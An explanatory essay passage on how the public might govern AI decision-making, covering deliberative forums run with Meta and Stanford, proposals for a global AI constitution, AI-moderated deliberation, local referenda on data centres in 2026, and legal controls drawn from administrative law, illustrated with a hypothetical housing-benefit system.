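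A second forum that month came closest to the subject of AI decision-making. Cohere, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta in consulting 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were cautious about complex medical or financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to give final approval. By that standard, a tenant's own agent could fill in the housing-benefit form but would have to ask the tenant before sending it. The safeguard does not apply to the ministry's system, because a tenant cannot veto a decision to refuse benefit.

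The forums taught people less about how AI works than readers might assume from the word "considered". Among the Americans who discussed glasses, the share who could correctly describe frontier AI (the most advanced models) rose from 51 to 79 per cent. But the share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40 to 47 per cent, and the share who could say what kind of data language models use stayed at about 13 per cent. How much this matters depends on the question. People can judge how bad a wrongful eviction is without knowing how a model learns, but that knowledge would help them judge whether an official reviewing the model's refusals would notice its mistakes.

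### Taiwan and California

Governments have tried similar methods. Taiwan's best-known scheme, vTaiwan, channels public input into national politics and relies on Polis, the website where people vote on one another's short statements. Users cannot reply to each other, which prevents quarrels but also means that voting there is at most a preparation for deliberation.

The Recursive Public project built on vTaiwan to discuss AI policy. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) explains that participants first used Polis to say which questions about AI mattered. A language model summarised the arguments and grouped similar ones, and another tool displayed them on a map. Participants then discussed one priority from the resulting list in depth and produced policy guidelines. In Meta's forums, by contrast, participants received a finished list of proposals.

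In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry held an online assembly of about 450 citizens on using AI to protect the integrity of information. California followed in 2025 with Engaged California, a state programme for online deliberation, and first used it to consult people about recovery from the Los Angeles fires that January.

### A constitution in three stages

Landemore would prefer a worldwide series of in-person assemblies but doubts that there is enough time. The August 2026 proposal therefore starts with the fastest method and replaces it in stages.

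In the first stage, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Within months, language models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI, with separate results for each region so that disagreements stay visible. In the second stage, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems facilitating, and could replace parts of it. In the third stage, local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally paired with referenda, would send their conclusions to a global assembly with the power to ratify, amend or replace the text.

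Landemore asks Anthropic to open the next revision of Claude's constitution to the public, Meta to turn its forums into a permanent global institution, and the United Nations to convene the final assembly. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the finished document would be unenforceable in court, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations.

Landemore accepts that chatbot users do not represent humanity, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. The models' own values are another difficulty. *The Economist* compared 25 models with responses to the World Values Survey and found their values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. Landemore suggests that a dialogue among several models would leave more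 of a record to check than a single model would, though a few companies would still control them all.

The proposal's deeper problem is that its first stage isn't deliberation. People would talk to a chatbot and meet nobody who disagrees with them, which is very close to the mass interviews that Anthropic has already run. If unconsidered opinions are a poor guide to AI, collecting a billion of them doesn't make them a better guide. Landemore argues that the later stages can replace the draft. But a first draft usually determines what people argue about afterwards, and a company that has already adopted a popular text has little reason to pay for the slower stages. The plan would be safer if the companies committed to all three stages before starting the first.

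### Which decisions to hand over

An assembly is too expensive to hold for every software update. Ovadya and colleagues consider the moral case for a democratic process strongest when a decision burdens or benefits people other than the decision-maker, those people cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process.

A housing-benefit system passes all three tests. The harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the tenant, who has no other ministry to apply to and may lose a home. Using AI glasses alone at home fails the first test. The tests are less helpful for cases between these two, because Ovadya and colleagues deliberately don't specify how large an effect has to be.

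The table applies the six levels of their Democracy Levels framework to the rule for refusing claims.

| Level | What happens in the housing-benefit country |
|---|---|
| 0 | The ministry sets the rule alone. |
| 1 | An assembly makes recommendations, and the ministry uses them as it sees fit. |
| 2 | The assembly writes the exact rule, which takes effect unless the ministry amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. |
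| 3 | The assembly's rule is binding, provided it is feasible and within the assembly's remit. |
| 4 | A binding assembly meets automatically under set conditions, such as before each new version of the system. |
| 5 | A system of democratic bodies, with checks on one another, also decides when and how assemblies meet. |

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues list emergencies and rapidly changing conditions as reasons to aim lower, and strong public interest or distrust of the authority as reasons to aim higher. They also warn against giving binding power to a poor process, such as one whose participants are uninformed or easy to manipulate. In practice, a process with more power is not always more representative. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews decisions on Facebook and Instagram posts, reaches level 4 on individual posts because its rulings are binding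 and regular, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. The Community Forums are meant to be representative but reach only level 1, because they inform the company without binding it. The experiment in which Americans wrote rules for Claude also reached about level 1.

The framework makes it harder for a company to describe a consultation as democratic control. But its higher levels require an authority to bind itself, and a company that can change its own rules can usually undo such a promise. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) argues that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create incentives for deliberation. Siu helps direct the Stanford laboratory, and so concedes this from inside Meta's programme.

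### AI as the moderator

Facilitators are expensive, and AI could do much of their work. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. A language model drafts several statements for the group, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects the statement with the best combined ranking. Members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. Members never spoke to each other, so the experiments are better evidence that AI can draft a compromise than that it can run a discussion.

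A single compromise can also hide disagreement. Lazar and Manuali describe a later approach, generative social choice, in which a language model writes a short list of statements instead of one. It aims for proportional representation, so that any group that is large enough and agrees enough among itself gets a statement that fits its view. In one trial, 84 per cent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". For a benefit system, such a list would show the ministry what the minority wants as well as what most people could accept.

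Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions. They argue that when people have conflicting interests and unequal power, a fair and transparent procedure matters in itself, and a model that predicts or rewrites opinions can't replace it. They think language models are better used to help people find information and hold leaders to account.

The public seems wary too. In a German survey experiment published in 2025, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be of lower quality. People who have used such a system are more positive. Over 90 per cent of the Americans in the forum on AI glasses agreed that Stanford's AI-assisted platform had given everyone an opportunity to take part, although 20 per cent thought it had sometimes tried to influence the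 group. The findings are compatible because people who dislike the idea would probably have declined the invitation. This is especially a problem when the topic is AI, since an AI moderator may drive away the people whose objections the organisers need to hear.

One response is to make the technology easier to question. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, ran workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin with an AI platform that deliberately interrupted the discussion so that participants would examine its assumptions. These interruptions, which they call "meaningful frictions", protect participants' control of the discussion but lose some of the speed that organisers wanted from AI.

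### Few people and someone else's agenda

For estimating public opinion, the 2023 forum's non-random sample is a bigger problem than its small number of participants, which critics often point to. A truly random sample of 393 people, the number of Americans in the forum, would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. But YouGov drew on people who had signed up to answer surveys, and only 9.4 per cent of those it interviewed went on to deliberate. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match each country's population by age, gender and education, but these weights can't correct for participants being unusually interested in chatbots or having the weekend free.

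The small number of participants in a deliberative poll creates another problem, because they have changed their minds and the rest of the country hasn't. A minister who follows the majority of participants may have to go against the majority of the public, and most voters will think they are being ignored. Ovadya and colleagues answer that people are busy and that democratic governance of AI doesn't need everyone's attention all the time. That is true, and voters accept juries on the same basis. But a juror decides one case under a law that the whole electorate had some part in making, whereas an assembly on AI might write the rule itself. Its members would need to give reasons that can persuade people who weren't there.

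Another objection is that organisers choose the agenda. Ohren and colleagues report the worry that when experts design the process, citizens do not help create the conditions under which they deliberate. Even selecting participants involves political choices. In the Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly on climate change, a selection algorithm designed to be fair left out people from Pacific Island states, which are among the places climate change affects most. Meta chose the countries for its 2023 forum, and the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should release them.

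The results also give readers reason to be cautious. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's figures for Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025 cover ten national samples. In all ten, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. Learning about AI may make people like it more, but the briefing may also have been too favourable to an industry that helped to organise the forums.

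Advocates can point to the independent vetting and to the 2022 participants, more than 80 per cent of whom thought the issue guide was balanced. The control-group comparisons are better evidence that the organisers didn't push everyone towards one answer. In 2023, one proposal said chatbots should draw on the views of international organisations even where these conflict with local ones. Relative to the control groups, its rating fell by about half a point in Brazil and rose by about half a point in Spain. If the organisers had pushed participants towards one answer, the ratings should have moved the same way in both countries. However, this doesn't show that Meta asked the right questions. For that, participants or an independent body would have to set the agenda, as participants did in the Recursive Public project.

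### Who keeps watch afterwards

Some political scientists think that even a flawless assembly would be the wrong model for democracy. They argue that people usually form political opinions as members of unions, churches, parties and campaigns, rather than alone before a discussion. Because these groups last, their members can strike bargains, remember who broke a promise and punish the offender at the next election. Lasting competition also helps losers accept results, since a group that loses today can hope to win later. An assembly's members go home when it ends, so they have no organisation to object if the ministry quietly drops their rule a year later.

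The algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States is a good example of what lasting groups can do. Its designers had to decide how much weight to give factors such as age and medical history, and so, in effect, who might live. David Robinson, who wrote a study of the dispute, describes how doctors and scientists dominated it at first and then had to make room for patients and donor families. These groups had not been selected at random or asked to set their interests aside. They disagreed about what fairness meant, but they kept meeting and eventually reached a compromise that most of them could accept.

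But that compromise took ten years, and engineers may replace a benefit system several times in that period. Kidney patients also shared doctors and hospitals. Tenants whom an AI system wrongly refused may never meet, and may not know the system made a mistake, so they are unlikely to form a lasting group without help. A random sample can at least include people whom no organisation represents.

The critics accept that assemblies can supplement ordinary politics, and advocates of deliberation don't need to claim more. In the housing-benefit country, an assembly could decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment. Tenants' associations could give evidence to the assembly, then check the ministry's figures every month and protest when the system breaks the rule.

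## The case for binding referenda

Supporters of binding referenda want officials to be bound by a public vote on whether AI may take over public decisions. Protests work only if officials give way, and most polls, forums and assemblies produce only advice, which officials can ignore.

Supporters of binding referenda argue partly from consent, saying that elected representatives hold power on loan from the voters and may use it but not give it away. John Locke argued in 1689 that a legislature could not transfer the power of making laws, because the people had only delegated it. A cabinet that adopts an AI system's rent ceilings every year with few changes comes close to transferring that power. Some countries have asked voters first. Denmark voted on the Maastricht Treaty and Ireland on the Nice Treaty, and both votes concerned the powers of European institutions over national ones.

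"Consent" applies only loosely to a referendum. If 52 per cent vote to let an AI system refuse housing-benefit claims, the other 48 per cent haven't consented to it. But they have had an equal vote and can check the count, which may be as close to everyone's consent as a large country can get.

Binding referenda can also let voters act without a governor's signature, as they did in Maine. Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. On 3 November 2026, voters in Maine approved three local moratoriums of six months each, Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

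### A referendum on fundamental questions

In March 2025, Virág Blazsek, a banking lawyer at the University of Leeds, proposed a national referendum on "the fundamental questions of AI" to a British parliamentary committee studying AI in financial services (Blazsek, 2025, *Written evidence submitted by Dr Virág Blazsek*). Blazsek told the committee that the problem was much bigger than finance. Blazsek argues that regulators cannot write good rules while basic philosophical questions about the technology remain open, because different answers lead to different rules. Citing "the principle of democratic authorisation", Blazsek says the people should answer questions that could reshape the economy and their own livelihoods. The University of Leeds' *Dr Virág Blazsek addresses AI in financial services in Parliamentary inquiry* adds that the vote should come before the country takes further steps.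 Until then, Blazsek would let financial firms use AI only as an assistant, with a human making every final decision.

The proposal doesn't list the questions or say whether the answers would bind the government. These gaps are connected, because a government can carry out a result only if the question is precise enough. Britain's 2011 referendum on its voting system was binding, and parliament had already passed the detailed law that a Yes vote would have brought into force. Nobody could draft such a law for "Should AI make decisions about people?", since a No would leave open which of thousands of systems to switch off. A court could enforce the answer to a narrower question, such as "May an AI system refuse a housing-benefit claim that no official has examined?"

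*A National Advisory Referendum on AI?* (Frazier, 2024) proposes that Congress hold a non-binding vote asking all Americans about AI and their work, data and communities, using postal and perhaps online ballots. Frazier argues that an ordinary poll would not be enough because it wouldn't prompt a campaign that educates voters or put enough pressure on Congress, and notes that plenty of polling on AI has not led Congress to act. Supporters of binding votes can reply that a larger advisory exercise might not lead Congress to act either. But the US Constitution provides no way to hold a binding national referendum, so an advisory vote is the most Congress could offer without a constitutional amendment.

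### What would count as buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence would make public agreement a condition for developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, launched the statement in October 2025. It calls for a ban on development that would end only after there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

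Because both conditions must hold, the public could veto superintelligence but could not approve a system that scientists consider unsafe. The ban would also stay in place if nobody ever asked the public.

The statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, cites an American poll as proof that buy-in is lacking. Only 5 per cent of respondents supported the current unregulated development, and 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The second figure measures support for that condition. If scientists did agree, some of the 64 per cent would presumably accept development and others would still refuse, but the poll doesn't show how many would do each.

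A better poll would ask directly whether to lift the ban, but it would still need a rule for reading the results. Suppose pollsters put the question to 1,000 randomly chosen people every month, and the government lifts the ban the first time a majority says yes. Suppose also that true support stays at 49 per cent all year. Sampling error alone gives each poll about a 26 per cent chance of showing a majority, so the chance that at least one of twelve polls does so is

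1 − 0.74¹² ≈ 0.97.

The ban would almost certainly fall within a year, although most people wanted to keep it. Requiring several majorities in a row would help. A referendum has no sampling error because it counts every vote, but not everyone votes. If 60 per cent of the electorate votes and 55 per cent of those say yes, only a third of the electorate has agreed. "Strong" buy-in seems to require more than that, perhaps approval from a minimum share of all registered voters.

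Repeated votes, like those on the Maastricht and Nice treaties, are a more serious problem. If companies could ask for a new vote every few years, they would need to win only once, because a later vote could hardly undo the invention of superintelligence. It is also unclear whose buy-in counts. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, and nobody has ever held a referendum across the rest of the world.

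### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the largest set of public votes on anything connected with AI. They sided against the industry in 40 of them. By Bonatesta's count, they approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of certain developments, including data centres.

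Nine of the 41 were advisory. The others had legal effect, and some changed a city's charter, which is its local constitution. The table paraphrases typical questions as described by Bonatesta, in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), and in *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a tracker run by a lobbying firm.

| Where | What the measure asked | Result | Legal effect |
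|---|---|---|---|
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts? | Yes | Binding |
| Wilmington, Ohio (four measures) | Rezone residential land so that data centres can go there? | No | Binding |
| Perry, Ohio | Make developers who want certain tax breaks give financial guarantees? | Yes | Binding |
| Bloomington, Illinois | Pause data-centre development? | Yes | Advisory |
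| Four townships in Madison County, Illinois | Permit data centres? | No | Advisory |

In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a co-founder of Conserve Ohio, which campaigned for restrictions, says that measures in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton passed with upwards of 70 per cent. A campaigner will pick out the biggest wins, so these margins are not typical.

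Voters can block the data centres AI depends on even when a rich company and their own officials want them. Meta plans a $1 billion data centre in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people, where voters approved a ban on data centres. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the plan.

Forty out of 41 is a poor estimate of national opinion, however. In a September count that Montminy cites, residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot, so most votes took place where opponents were already organised. An NBC News exit poll cited by Stanciuc is better evidence of wider opinion. In that poll, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, but this figure combines people who dislike AI with people who want the data centre built elsewhere.

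None of the 41 measures asked whether AI should make decisions. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water and electricity demand, noise, land and pressure on local grids. Someone could vote against a data centre because of the noise and still welcome an AI system that pays their housing benefit within a day. The ban would not affect that system, because the agency could run it on computers in another state.

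Enough local bans could still slow the whole industry. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. Voters who want less AI in government might see bans as their only way to get it, but bans are crude because a shortage of computing power would affect a cancer researcher as much as a benefit agency.

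Binding votes are also less secure than they sound, because state legislatures can often override local rules or make it harder to put questions on the ballot. However, *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States* (Sabino, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Missouri and Montana wrote a fundamental right to direct democracy into their constitutions, while voters elsewhere rejected proposals to curtail ballot initiatives.

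### Votes on decisions made by machines

No country appears to have held a national referendum on whether AI may make public decisions. California held the closest statewide equivalent in 2020.

Under cash bail, people awaiting trial go free if they can pay. California passed a law to replace it with a risk assessment, which would estimate how likely each person was to flee or commit another crime. Judges would use the estimate in deciding whom to release. Before the law took effect, opponents forced a binding referendum on it, Proposition 25. The law was repealed when 56.41 per cent voted No, according to Ballotpedia's *California Elimination of Cash Bail Referendum (2020)*.

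The campaigns for and against Proposition 25 disagreed about whether a machine would decide anything. In the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Referendum on Law That Replaced Money Bail*, opponents called the system "computer-based profiling" and warned that it would discriminate against minorities and poor people. Supporters answered, "Computer algorithms don't make the decisions, judges do." KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* likewise describes the assessments as advice to judges, who would have made the final decision. Whether this was AI decision-making depends on how often judges would have followed the score, and the guide didn't include that information.

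The result is also hard to interpret, because one ballot paper covered two changes. A voter who thought bail unfair and distrusted algorithms had to accept one or the other. Some No voters wanted to keep bail and may not have cared about the algorithm at all. Nor did the vote get rid of the algorithms. EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) notes that parts of California already used such tools, and the defeated law would have made them mandatory across the state. (EPIC is a privacy group that criticises these tools as biased.)

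The Swiss canton of Zürich has come closer to asking voters about machines in general. Campaigners there proposed a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which would include a right not to be judged by a machine, according to the Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»*. The cantonal parliament opposed the initiative by 170 votes to 5, but backed a milder amendment by 100 votes to 75, under which the canton would protect fundamental rights in the digital sphere. Both texts were put to voters on 30 November 2025, according to the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Ergebnisse, Publikation* (2025).

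The initiative was a general proposal, which leaves parliament to draft the article. Parliament would have to decide what "judged by a machine" covers. It might mean only a refusal that no human has seen, or it might include a score that an official nearly always follows. Most of the right's practical effect depends on that choice. The initiative also combined this right with others, such as a right to live offline, so it could not isolate voters' opinion of machine judgement any better than Proposition 25 could.

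### Automated plebiscites

Altman (2026), a political scientist who has long defended citizens' votes, now thinks AI could ruin them. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* describes initiatives and referenda as "safety valves" because people who can force a vote on a grievance are less likely to protest in the streets. But they work this way only if voters hear competing arguments, groups such as unions and charities are strong enough to challenge a powerful campaign, and people trust the result.

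The work involved used to limit the number of initiatives. Campaigners needed lawyers to write a text that would withstand a court challenge, then thousands of volunteer hours to collect signatures. Altman expects AI to remove these obstacles. A language model can draft the law in seconds. Other software can identify the residents who are easiest to persuade and send volunteers to their doors at the best time of day. As signatures come in, thousands of fake personas can celebrate online, persuading real people that a movement exists and that they should join it.

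The campaign might no longer be a public debate. Altman imagines an initiative against immigration in which AI sends a pensioner a video about the cost of pensions and a young environmentalist one about overpopulation. Opponents who never see these videos can't rebut them. The result would be what Altman calls an "automated plebiscite", in which citizens formally propose a law and vote for it, but AI has done much of the persuading.

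The danger is greatest when the vote is about AI. In the housing-benefit example, the company that supplies the system could lose its contract, and it might also own the best persuasion software. Tenants' associations would have neither the money nor the software.

So far the evidence for this forecast is thin. Altman's real examples of hasty votes are Hungary's 2025 consultation on whether Ukraine should join the European Union and Qatar's 2024 referendum to end elections to its legislative council. Governments started both, and Altman objects that they left too little time for debate. Ohio is a counterexample. Campaigners there tried to put a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts to a statewide vote, but according to Montminy they failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July 2026. Yet in an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured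 a temporary ban on new data centres. If AI had already made signature drives easy, a cause this popular should have qualified for the ballot. Ruddock also reports that groups aligned with the AI industry spent millions on the 2026 elections and achieved little. But this is limited reassurance about votes on AI itself, because people may be harder to persuade about a building site down the road than about software they never see.

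Altman's remedies are meant to work without demanding much of voters:

- The law would require a machine-readable watermark on AI-generated political content, and platforms would have to label it.
- A compulsory cooling-off period, with organised public debate, would separate an initiative's qualification from the vote.
- Anyone who funded or ran a campaign of fake supporters would face strict financial and legal penalties.
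- Civic groups and journalists would get publicly funded AI tools for checking claims and summarising ballot measures.
- Independent auditors would inspect the AI systems that campaigns and public agencies use, and platforms would slow the spread of unverified claims.

Altman admits that AI models can already remove watermarks. The proposed summaries are also hard to reconcile with Altman's own warning that simple AI summaries leave voters feeling informed when they have missed the trade-offs. The cooling-off period looks the most dependable, because it doesn't require anyone to detect what a machine wrote. Although it adds delay, it gives opponents time to find out what the other side is telling people and respond.

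### Deliberating first, then voting

A delay is useful only if voters learn something during it. In a deliberative referendum, informed public discussion comes before the vote. A citizens' assembly might draft the question, or a small panel might study a question already on the ballot and report to the voters. This is the best reply to the charge that voters are uninformed, because millions of voters need only consider the work of a few people like themselves who have studied the issue.

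Ireland used a citizens' assembly to prepare for its 2018 abortion referendum. Ninety-nine randomly chosen citizens, with a judge as chair, spent five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 on the constitution's abortion clause. They heard from doctors, lawyers and women affected by the law, and recommended replacing the clause. A parliamentary committee examined their proposals, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters approved repeal. The assembly could not change the constitution itself, so its members and the campaigners had to convince the rest of the country, which a company's forum never has to do.

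Irish voters sometimes reject proposals that come out of this process. In March 2024, about 68 per cent voted against an amendment on family and about 74 per cent against one on care. An assembly had called for changes in both areas, but the government wrote its own wording, which included a weaker promise to support carers. A government can therefore lose the vote if it uses an assembly's reputation to promote a different text.

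Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review examines ballot measures that campaigners have already written. A panel of about two dozen randomly chosen voters spends several days questioning both campaigns and independent experts. It then writes a one-page statement of the main facts and the best arguments on each side, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every household before the vote. In 2010 a panel studied Measure 73, which proposed longer minimum sentences for certain repeat offenders. Twenty-one of the 24 members opposed the measure after their review, but it passed with about 57 per cent of the vote. A panel's findings can inform voters only if they read and trust them.

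Even so, a panel like this would have improved the argument over Proposition 25. California's voter guide printed each campaign's claims with a notice that no official agency had checked them for accuracy. A panel could have asked judges in counties that already used risk assessments how often they departed from the score. In the housing-benefit country, a panel could ask the ministry how often officials overrule a refusal, so voters would know whether "an official can overrule it" means much in practice.

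The Irish process took about a year and a half from the assembly's first work on abortion to the vote, so voters couldn't approve each new version of a benefit system this way. But they can set a limit that still makes sense after the software changes, as two of the data-centre measures did. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires one for any project above $450 million on the site of a former General Motors plant, where, according to Ballotpedia News, a developer had proposed an $8 billion data centre. A benefit law could similarly let the ministry improve its software as often as it liked, but require the voters' permission before the ministry let the system refuse claims, stop payments or take on another benefit.

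## The case against letting public opinion decide

Sceptics would object even to that vote. They would say that parliament could write the same limit into the benefit law, and that voters who disliked it could elect a different parliament. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the general call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. But sceptics have different reasons, which rule out different uses of public opinion. Some distrust polls, some think existing law can control AI, and some worry about the individual tenant. Others care only about results, a standard that counts against politicians as much as voters.

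### Wishes without prices

The political scientist Weissberg (2001), in *Why Policymakers Should Ignore Public Opinion Polls*, divides what people tell pollsters about policy into wishes and preferences. A wish is for something nobody can have, such as a world without pollution, while a preference is for something a government could do. Neither is a policy choice, because whoever makes a policy choice has to give up something else, often settle for second best, and answer for what goes wrong.

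In the housing-benefit country, people might wish that the AI never refused a valid claim and prefer that an official check every refusal. They can choose whether to require those checks only when someone tells them who will pay the officials and how much longer tenants will wait for a decision.

Leaving out the risks can change the result of a poll. In 1999 ABC News asked Americans about sending troops to Kosovo if the air campaign failed, and 57 per cent were in favour. Support fell to 44 per cent when the question mentioned "some casualties", and to 26 per cent when it mentioned a thousand.

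Vague questions can reverse the meaning of an answer. The American government spent $336.6 billion on health care in 1996. Weissberg imagines one person who thinks it spends $100 billion and wants to triple that, and another who thinks it spends a trillion and wants to halve it. The first would tell a pollster "increase" and the second "reduce", although the first wants $300 billion, which is less than the government already spends, and the second wants $500 billion, which is much more. A poll on whether the benefit system should be "stricter" would have the same fault unless the question included how many valid claims the system already refuses.

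The Kosovo figures also support the case for letting public opinion decide. People took the risk into account as soon as the pollster named it, so the fault was partly in the question. Weissberg replies that choosing which risk to name is political, and that each interest group would sponsor polls with its own estimate. The same would happen with AI, because the ministry and its critics would quote different error rates.

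Researchers have also tried to put prices into surveys. In a "budget pie", participants divide play money between public services. In contingent valuation, they learn how much a project would raise their own taxes before saying whether they want it. Weissberg thinks both methods are too expensive and too demanding. In one study of budget pies, only about half of the low-income participants could manage a three-part budget for policing, so tenants on housing benefit might struggle with a similar survey.

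The objection about expense has aged. A good face-to-face poll could cost more than $100,000 in 2001, whereas AI interviewers like Anthropic's can now question people on a far larger scale. The demands on respondents haven't changed, but weighing wrongful refusals against wrongful payments is much simpler than balancing a national budget, and the trade-off is already in the question. (Weissberg also doubts that briefing would help, because people soon get bored. The people who gave up a weekend for Meta's forum are a counterexample, although they had volunteered.)

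Weissberg wants elected representatives to decide because they have staff, budgets and colleagues to bargain with, and because voters can hold them to account. This is a good reason to prefer a parliamentary debate on the refusal threshold to a telephone poll, but it doesn't apply if parliament never debates the threshold and an engineer picks it.

The argument counts against using ordinary polls to set the system's aims, to authorise it, or to decide whether humans should take over again, but not against using them to monitor it. Weissberg accepts that polls can properly measure job performance, and tenants can report that their rent money came late without knowing what the system costs.

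### The controls that already exist

Legislatures have long supervised bodies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons for AI from American administrative law, which controls government agencies. AI systems present two problems that Congress also faces with agencies. Congress creates an agency because it lacks the expertise to do the job itself, which also makes the agency hard to check. The agency may also drift from its purpose, for example by siding with the industry it regulates.

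Caputo writes mainly about AI that helps govern other AI, for instance by proposing the level of risk at which a company must run full safety tests. The same legal tools would suit a benefit system.

| Tool | What American law demands | What it could mean for housing benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | Congress must give the agency a principle to follow, not just a grant of power | The benefit law states how sure the system must be before it refuses a claim |
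| Major questions | Congress must be explicit when it hands over a very important decision | A clause about "using computers" does not let the ministry automate refusals |
| True reasons | The agency must give its real reasons, not plausible ones made up later | The refusal letter names the facts that led the system to refuse |
| Hard-look review | A court checks that the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record | A court asks whether the ministry studied wrongful refusals before it changed the threshold |
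| Notice and comment | The agency announces a proposed rule and considers the public's comments | Tenants see a new threshold in draft, and the ministry answers their objections |

A judge doesn't need to understand machine learning to apply most of these. When Britain's housing-benefit algorithm became less accurate, a court with such powers could have asked what the department knew about the decline and why it kept using the algorithm.

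True reasons are harder to obtain. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for rulings on unemployment benefit. An AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend a ruling and write the analysis, and a human referee who agreed would sign it. The tool was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy, so signing would be much easier than objecting. The claimant would receive a letter signed by the referee, but the reasons in it would be written by the machine and might not be why it recommended the ruling.

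Caputo is more hopeful, because researchers can study an AI model's internal workings and read the reasoning it writes before it answers. These might reveal more about the model's decisions than anyone can learn about a human agency's. This is plausible for a simple scoring formula, because anyone with the formula can recompute the score. A language model's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because it may not match the process that produced the answer.

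Advocates of public input can reply that these controls work only after a legislature has written a meaningful principle. American courts have very rarely struck down a law for lacking one. A judge might well accept a statute requiring the system to "pay eligible tenants promptly and accurately", but the ministry would still have to decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment.

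Administrative law also binds agencies, not companies, so it gives nobody a hearing on the rules for a chatbot. Caputo suggests that AI companies copy some of administrative law's checks, such as requiring a human to approve any huge shift in how AI allocates safety testing. But a company that broke its own procedure would not have to explain itself to a judge. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that much of administrative law doesn't fit AI.

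With these controls, parliament would authorise the system and could withdraw its powers, while courts would help to monitor it. Binding public votes would be unnecessary, but public advice would still be welcome. Caputo recommends public participation because people affected by a rule often know things its drafters don't, and because hearing from them makes the rule more legitimate. A poll or an assembly could therefore inform the system's aims, as long as parliament or the ministry made the final decision. It might even improve on notice and comment, which draws responses only from people with time to write in.

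### One wrongly refused tenant

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one person looked into the result. Huq (2020) describes the case in *A Right to a Human Decision*, drawing on a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. If nine in ten voters had approved the background check, the decision against Taylor would still have been wrong. A decision can have majority support and still conflict with basic rights, in which case a supreme court may overrule it (König and Wenzelburger, 2026, *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*).

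The same is true of a majority in parliament, so this is an argument for courts and appeals, not for letting politicians decide instead of voters. Few supporters of public input would disagree, because they don't want votes on individual cases either. It is harder to say what someone like Taylor should be entitled to.

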